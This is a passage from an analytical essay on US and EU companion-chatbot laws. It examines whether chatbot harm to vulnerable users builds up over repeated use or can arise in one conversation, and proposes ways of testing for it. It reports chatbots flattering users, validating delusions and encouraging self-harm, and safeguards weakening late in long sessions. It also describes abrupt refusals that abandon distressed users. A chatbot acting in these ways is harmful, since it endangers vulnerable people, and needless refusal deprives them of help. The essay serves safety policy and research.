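New York's first law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, comes closest to the assumption that only repeated exposure matters. According to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), it covers chatbots designed to simulate a "sustained" relationship. To qualify, a chatbot must retain information from earlier interactions or sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law therefore probably doesn't cover a chatbot that forgets each user when the session ends, even if a single conversation with it does serious harm.

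The law protects users immediately on the chatbots it covers. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start and at least every three hours during continued use. The governor's announcement, reprinted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, presents the notices as a way to "interrupt extended use".

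California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot partly by its "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". This criterion concerns what the chatbot can do, so the law protects users even in their first conversation with it. Operators need a protocol against self-harm content for all users. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The persuasion trials were all far too short for that reminder to appear.

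Both states passed stricter laws for minors in 2026. California's is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law replaces the three-hour reminder with default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). By default, the chatbot also can't use earlier conversations in later ones, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings.

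These limits concern the amount of use, but other parts of the law do not. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, or from flattering a child excessively, all of which can happen in one reply. Before releasing a new chatbot, they must also assess its risks, including foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm, neither of which has to result from repeated use. However, the law measures psychological harm by its effect on "a reasonable child", which might let an operator disregard harm that only an unusually vulnerable child would suffer.

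For the first six months of 2027, California will also apparently require neither the old reminder nor the new time limits. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its new duties start on 1 July. The text deletes the old reminder without giving a later date for the deletion.

New York's second law, in force from 1 January 2027, departs furthest from the assumption that only repeated exposure matters. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) prohibits 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors if they occur "at any point" in an interaction. These include flattery, claims to have human emotions, and replies that facilitate suicide or disordered eating. The law applies to generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not it remembers earlier sessions. It also bars a chatbot from using health or personal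 details that the user shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours earlier.

| Law | Rules that depend on long or repeated use | Rules that apply from the first message |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Covers only chatbots that retain earlier information; notice every three hours | Notice at the start; referral to crisis services |
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Covers only chatbots able to sustain a relationship; break reminder every three hours for known minors | Self-harm protocol for all users |
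| California, Adam's Law (2026) | Same definition; default limits on time and memory for minors | Measures to prevent harmful replies to minors |
| New York, 2026 | Limits on using personal details from earlier sessions | Ban on 12 unsafe features for minors |

European law focuses instead on the method of influence. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits harmful manipulation. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives chatbots that promote self-harm as an example, without specifying how often a person must use them. Heavy use alone does not seem to be enough for the prohibition to apply. According to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the official guidelines treat companion systems designed to increase engagement as unlikely to cause significant harm if they avoid manipulation and deception.

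The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. To assess manipulation well, they would need to test single conversations as well as repeated ones, because open argument can change opinions within minutes.

### Why repetition looks necessary

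*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) makes the best case for focusing on harm that builds up over time. Some users drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. They may sleep less, withdraw from other people and think about little except the chatbot, even if no single reply looks dangerous.

Several deaths fit this description. Adam Raine, who was 16, had exchanged more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT over a period of months about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. A 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself after months of conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to support his belief that she had poisoned him. In both cases, the conversations went on long enough for the chatbot to make things worse, but also for an illness to develop for other reasons.

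Morrin mainly criticizes safety tests, many of which examine one reply or a handful. Such tests can miss a chatbot that responds sensibly at first but gradually comes to agree with a delusion. But Morrin stops short of assuming that only repeated exposure counts. Morrin says that risk "often" builds up, and still considers checks on individual replies essential for immediate dangers.

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues also argue in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) that tests of isolated replies miss harm that builds up. They collected 18 reported cases, three for each of six problems, including psychosis, anorexia and suicide. From these they generated 2,160 scenarios in which a user gets worse over three to five stages, and ran each one with four language models. Another model judged that about 37% of the replies made further harm more likely and 53%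 made it less likely.

These percentages describe deliberately difficult scenarios, not ordinary use. The simulation can't show that the chatbots caused harm to build up, because the users' decline was scripted. The judging model was given the scenario but not the earlier messages, so it rated each reply separately. If its ratings are right, more than 51,000 replies were harmful on their own.

### A long conversation is different from many conversations

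Safeguards seem to weaken as conversations get longer, as OpenAI has acknowledged. In October 2025, it published results from a test of conversations about suicide and self-harm that ran to 40 turns. According to Morrin, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations went on, while the October version was more stable. Anthropic published results from a similar test in December, apparently with 15 turns, but gave only overall scores, which can't show whether replies got worse during a conversation.

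This evidence is about turns within one conversation. Someone can reach turn 40 on the first evening, while a person who has a short chat every day for a year may never reach it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to break its intended boundaries late in a single session with the journalist Kevin Roose, and Microsoft responded by temporarily capping session length. If length weakens safeguards, a first conversation can be dangerous just because it lasts for hours.

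Memory makes the distinction less clear. A chatbot that brings earlier conversations into each new one may behave as if they were all one long conversation. Adam's Law addresses this possibility by requiring operators to guard against "degradation" of their safety measures if they provide memory by default to users aged 16 or over.

Safeguards can also fail at the start of a conversation. Morrin describes a test in which a user mentions losing their job and then asks a factual question that hints at suicidal intent. GPT-5 was told to act as a therapist, but it answered the literal question.

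### Three ways that harm could depend on repetition

The simplest possibility is accumulation. Suppose each session adds an effect *e*, and a share ρ (the Greek letter rho) of the total survives until the next session. After many sessions, the total approaches

*e* + ρ*e* + ρ²*e* + … = *e*/(1 − ρ).

If half of the effect survives, endless repetition only doubles the effect of one session. If nine tenths survives, repetition multiplies it by ten.

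How much of a session's effect remains by the next session depends on the gap between them. In the study of political opinions by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. The table is based on the assumption that effects fade smoothly at that rate.

| Time between sessions | Share that survives (ρ) | Eventual total, compared with one session |
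|---|---|---|
| A month | 0.40 | 1.7 times |
| A week | 0.81 | 5.2 times |
| A day | 0.97 | 33 times |

The last row can't be right for opinions, because a nine-point shift multiplied by 33 would be about 300 points on a 100-point scale. Later sessions must add less than the first, perhaps because people have already heard the arguments or because those who are easy to persuade have already changed their minds. The table still shows why monthly and daily use can have very different consequences, even if every conversation is the same. Accumulation is no reason to ignore the first session, which has an effect of *e* however many others follow.

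Alternatively, effects may build up as before but cause no visible change until they reach a threshold, when the person stops sleeping, for example, or begins to believe a delusion. If ρ is one half, the total is 1.75*e* after three sessions and 1.875*e* after four, so someone with a threshold of 1.8*e* would cross it in the fourth session. Someone with a threshold above 2*e* would never cross it, but one session is enough if the threshold is below *e*.

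The threshold model best supports the repeated-exposure assumption, but only for people who start far from the threshold. Someone already in crisis may start close to it. A test that excludes distressed volunteers would then make a single conversation look safe, even though it could push people like them past the threshold.

The third possibility is that each conversation carries a small independent chance of harm, *p*. A user might happen to ask about something dangerous on a day when the chatbot answers badly. The chance of harm at some point in *n* conversations is

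1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Under this model, effects don't build up in a person from one conversation to the next. Heavy users are at greater risk only because they have more conversations in which something can go wrong, much as people who drive more have more accidents.

### Why case reports cannot settle the question

If every conversation carried the same independent chance of serious harm, most cases would still involve heavy users. Suppose that 10% of a million people have 500 conversations each, the rest have ten, and the chance of serious harm is one in 100,000 per conversation (an invented figure).

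| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| People | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Conversations each | 10 | 500 |
| Risk per person | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| People harmed | 90 | 499 |

About 85% of the people harmed would be heavy users, even though no conversation made the next one more dangerous. On average, those heavy users would have had about 250 conversations before they were harmed. A journalist looking into their cases would find months of chats and could easily conclude that the harm had built up gradually. Only about ten of the 589 people would be harmed in their first conversation.

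Publicly known cases may also over-represent heavy use. Thousands of messages give a family or a lawyer strong evidence that a chatbot was involved, but nobody may think to look for one short conversation. Heavy use may also be partly a symptom of becoming unwell.

Repetition may still be harmful. In some cases, the transcripts seem to show a chatbot and a user reinforcing each other's ideas over time, which independent chance doesn't explain. But all three models predict severe cases among heavy users, so a list of such cases alone can't show which model is right.

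Under the independent-chance model, the hundredth conversation is as risky as the first, whereas under the threshold model, the risk should be low at first for most people and rise later. To test this, researchers would need to know how many people reached their hundredth conversation unharmed, and case reports don't include those people.

If a few users are very vulnerable and come to harm early, those who remain are less vulnerable on average. The risk per conversation could then appear to fall with use, even if it was rising for each individual. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing people who had similar mental health before they started using a chatbot.

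### Which model fits which harm

The trials suggest that no single model covers every kind of harm.

| Harm | Model that fits best | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off act, such as signing or donating | Independent chance | Strong that one session is enough |
| A dangerous idea that the person then acts on every day | Independent chance | Weak, mainly one medical case |
| A false belief | Accumulation, with a large first step | Strong for the first step, weak for what follows |
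| Slower recovery after a trauma | Threshold, with distressed people close to it | Weak and disputed |
| Attachment to a chatbot | Accumulation or a threshold | Moderate |
| Delusions and suicidal crises | Unknown | Case reports only |

The petition and donation experiments show that influencing a one-off act does not require many sessions. They did not test whether a second or third attempt would have worked equally well, so treating each attempt as an independent chance of success is only the simplest model that fits the results. The acts were harmless, but there is no obvious reason why one conversation could lead only to harmless acts.

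In the bromide case, the harm built up with each meal, so a rule based on the number of chatbot sessions would not count the repeated exposure that caused it.

It is harder to say whether the risk of false beliefs grows with repeated exposure. One conversation can create a false belief, but nobody has tested whether a second conversation with the same message adds much. Some effects, such as the boost flattery gives to people's opinion of themselves, may wear off between sessions instead of accumulating.

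Repetition matters most clearly for attachment, but even there the effects of sessions don't seem to simply add up. If each session with a friendly chatbot had added the 1.3 points found a month after a single session, and nothing had faded, 20 sessions would have raised people's wish for AI companionship by 26 points. The actual difference after four weeks was about 6. But the 1.3-point estimate was so imprecise that the true effect of one session could be zero, as we would expect if attachment grew only after a certain number of sessions.

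No suitable trials exist for delusions and suicidal crises, which matter most. Harm could plausibly build up over repeated conversations, particularly for delusions, because a person needs time to organise their life around a false idea. A suicidal crisis can be much shorter. In suicide prevention trials, one conversation at the right time may have helped, so it would be unwise to assume that one at the wrong time can't do harm.

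If the assumption is wrong for some of these harms, limits on use can still be worthwhile, because fewer conversations mean less risk under all three models. But it would then be a mistake to exempt a chatbot from testing or safeguards because people use it only once.

### Testing a first conversation

Developers could begin with simulated users. Morrin describes SIM-VAIL, an automated test that combines five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as support for a false belief or encouragement to do something risky. Each of the 30 resulting scenarios runs for up to ten turns, and the test scores individual turns as well as the whole conversation. It can therefore find a harmful first reply and show whether later replies get worse.

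Testing with simulated users is inexpensive and harms nobody, but it can't show what a reply does to a person. Morrin points out that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

Trials with people would have to measure the change directly. Morrin proposes asking participants after each conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers could also record how participants sleep that night. Assigning vulnerable people to a chatbot that researchers expect to harm them would be unethical, but a supervised trial could compare two versions that are both in public use or about to be released, such as one that flatters users more than the other.

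A follow-up after a month would separate lasting effects from a brief change in mood. It would also identify people who acted on what the chatbot told them. Waiting for the results would delay a release by at least a month, which is a serious drawback in an industry that replaces its models so quickly. Developers could instead release the model while the follow-up continued, but this would expose users to it before the results were known. Even a month may be too short, because the harm in the burn trial of trauma debriefing was unclear at three months and much clearer at 13.

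Trials should also report how many people got clearly worse in the chatbot group and in the control group. The control group is essential for this too, because some people get worse whatever they talk about, as happened in the trial of personal advice.

No realistic trial can rule out rare harm. If *n* people use a chatbot and none of them suffers a certain harm, the true risk could still be as high as about

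3/*n*,

because a risk of that size would produce no cases about 5% of the time. A spotless trial with 3,000 people is therefore compatible with a risk of one in 1,000. Among a million users, that would be 1,000 people.

Researchers have to study harms this rare in ordinary use. Morrin suggests that doctors report suspected cases, that consenting patients donate their transcripts, and that researchers link the transcripts to health records such as hospital admissions. With data on unaffected users as well, researchers could see how risk changes from the first conversation to the hundredth. But transcripts about mental health are extremely private, and people willing to share them may differ from those who aren't.

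The smaller tests would fit well in pre-release risk assessments. Adam's Law requires operators to summarise the results of any evaluation they have done of each harm and describe their methods, but it does not specify how many conversations a test should cover, so an operator could test only long relationships or only single replies. Regulators could ask for results from a first conversation with a distressed user as well as from extended use.

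### The cost of protecting everyone from the first message

A safeguard that acts on the first message has little information about the user. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 1,000 is at serious risk, and a system correctly flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a million first conversations, it would flag 900 people who are at risk and 9,990 who are not, so about one alert in 12 would be correct. Any system that looks for a rare problem will raise many false alarms unless it is extremely accurate.

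The harm from a false alarm depends on how the chatbot responds. If it adds a crisis line number and continues the conversation, the user loses a few seconds. If it ends the conversation, nearly 10,000 people lose whatever help they came for, and so do the 900 who needed it most. Morrin compares an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out of the room. People who leave psychotherapy early tend to do worse, and a dropped call to a crisis line can interrupt someone who is calming down. This evidence about chatbots is indirect, but it is a good reason to test how they end difficult conversations as well as whether they refuse.

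Rules aimed at repeated use can also remove useful protection. If a teenager mentions suicide on Monday, a chatbot that remembers this on Tuesday can respond more carefully to an ambiguous question. New York's 2026 law appears to prohibit this, because it bars the use of mental health information from any earlier session and has no stated safety exception. California's law has such an exception, because its definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe. New York also bans unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response, which could make a chatbot less likely to ask a worried teenager how they are.

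Critics of the New York law make a broader version of this objection. Sepe (2026), writing for a technology industry association, argues in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* that the bill's vague definitions would discourage useful AI for young people, and that the bill should apply only to children under 13. The association's members have an obvious interest in lighter rules, but independent observers share some of the concern. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

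In 2025, California's governor vetoed an even broader bill, AB 1064, which would have barred children from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the governor vetoed it because it might have amounted to a ban on children's use of chatbots. Hardly any general chatbot could meet such a standard, since one that can discuss a subject can probably say something harmful about it.

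Adam's Law is narrower, but it could still restrict the kind of help that single-session research supports. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from trying to treat a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and regulated as a medical device. A general chatbot that led a depressed 15-year-old through an action plan like the ABC Project's might count as attempting treatment, although the project reduced teenagers' depression in a large trial. A stand-alone programme that runs once and remembers nothing would probably be exempt because it can't sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, but so would a badly designed one that made children worse in one sitting.
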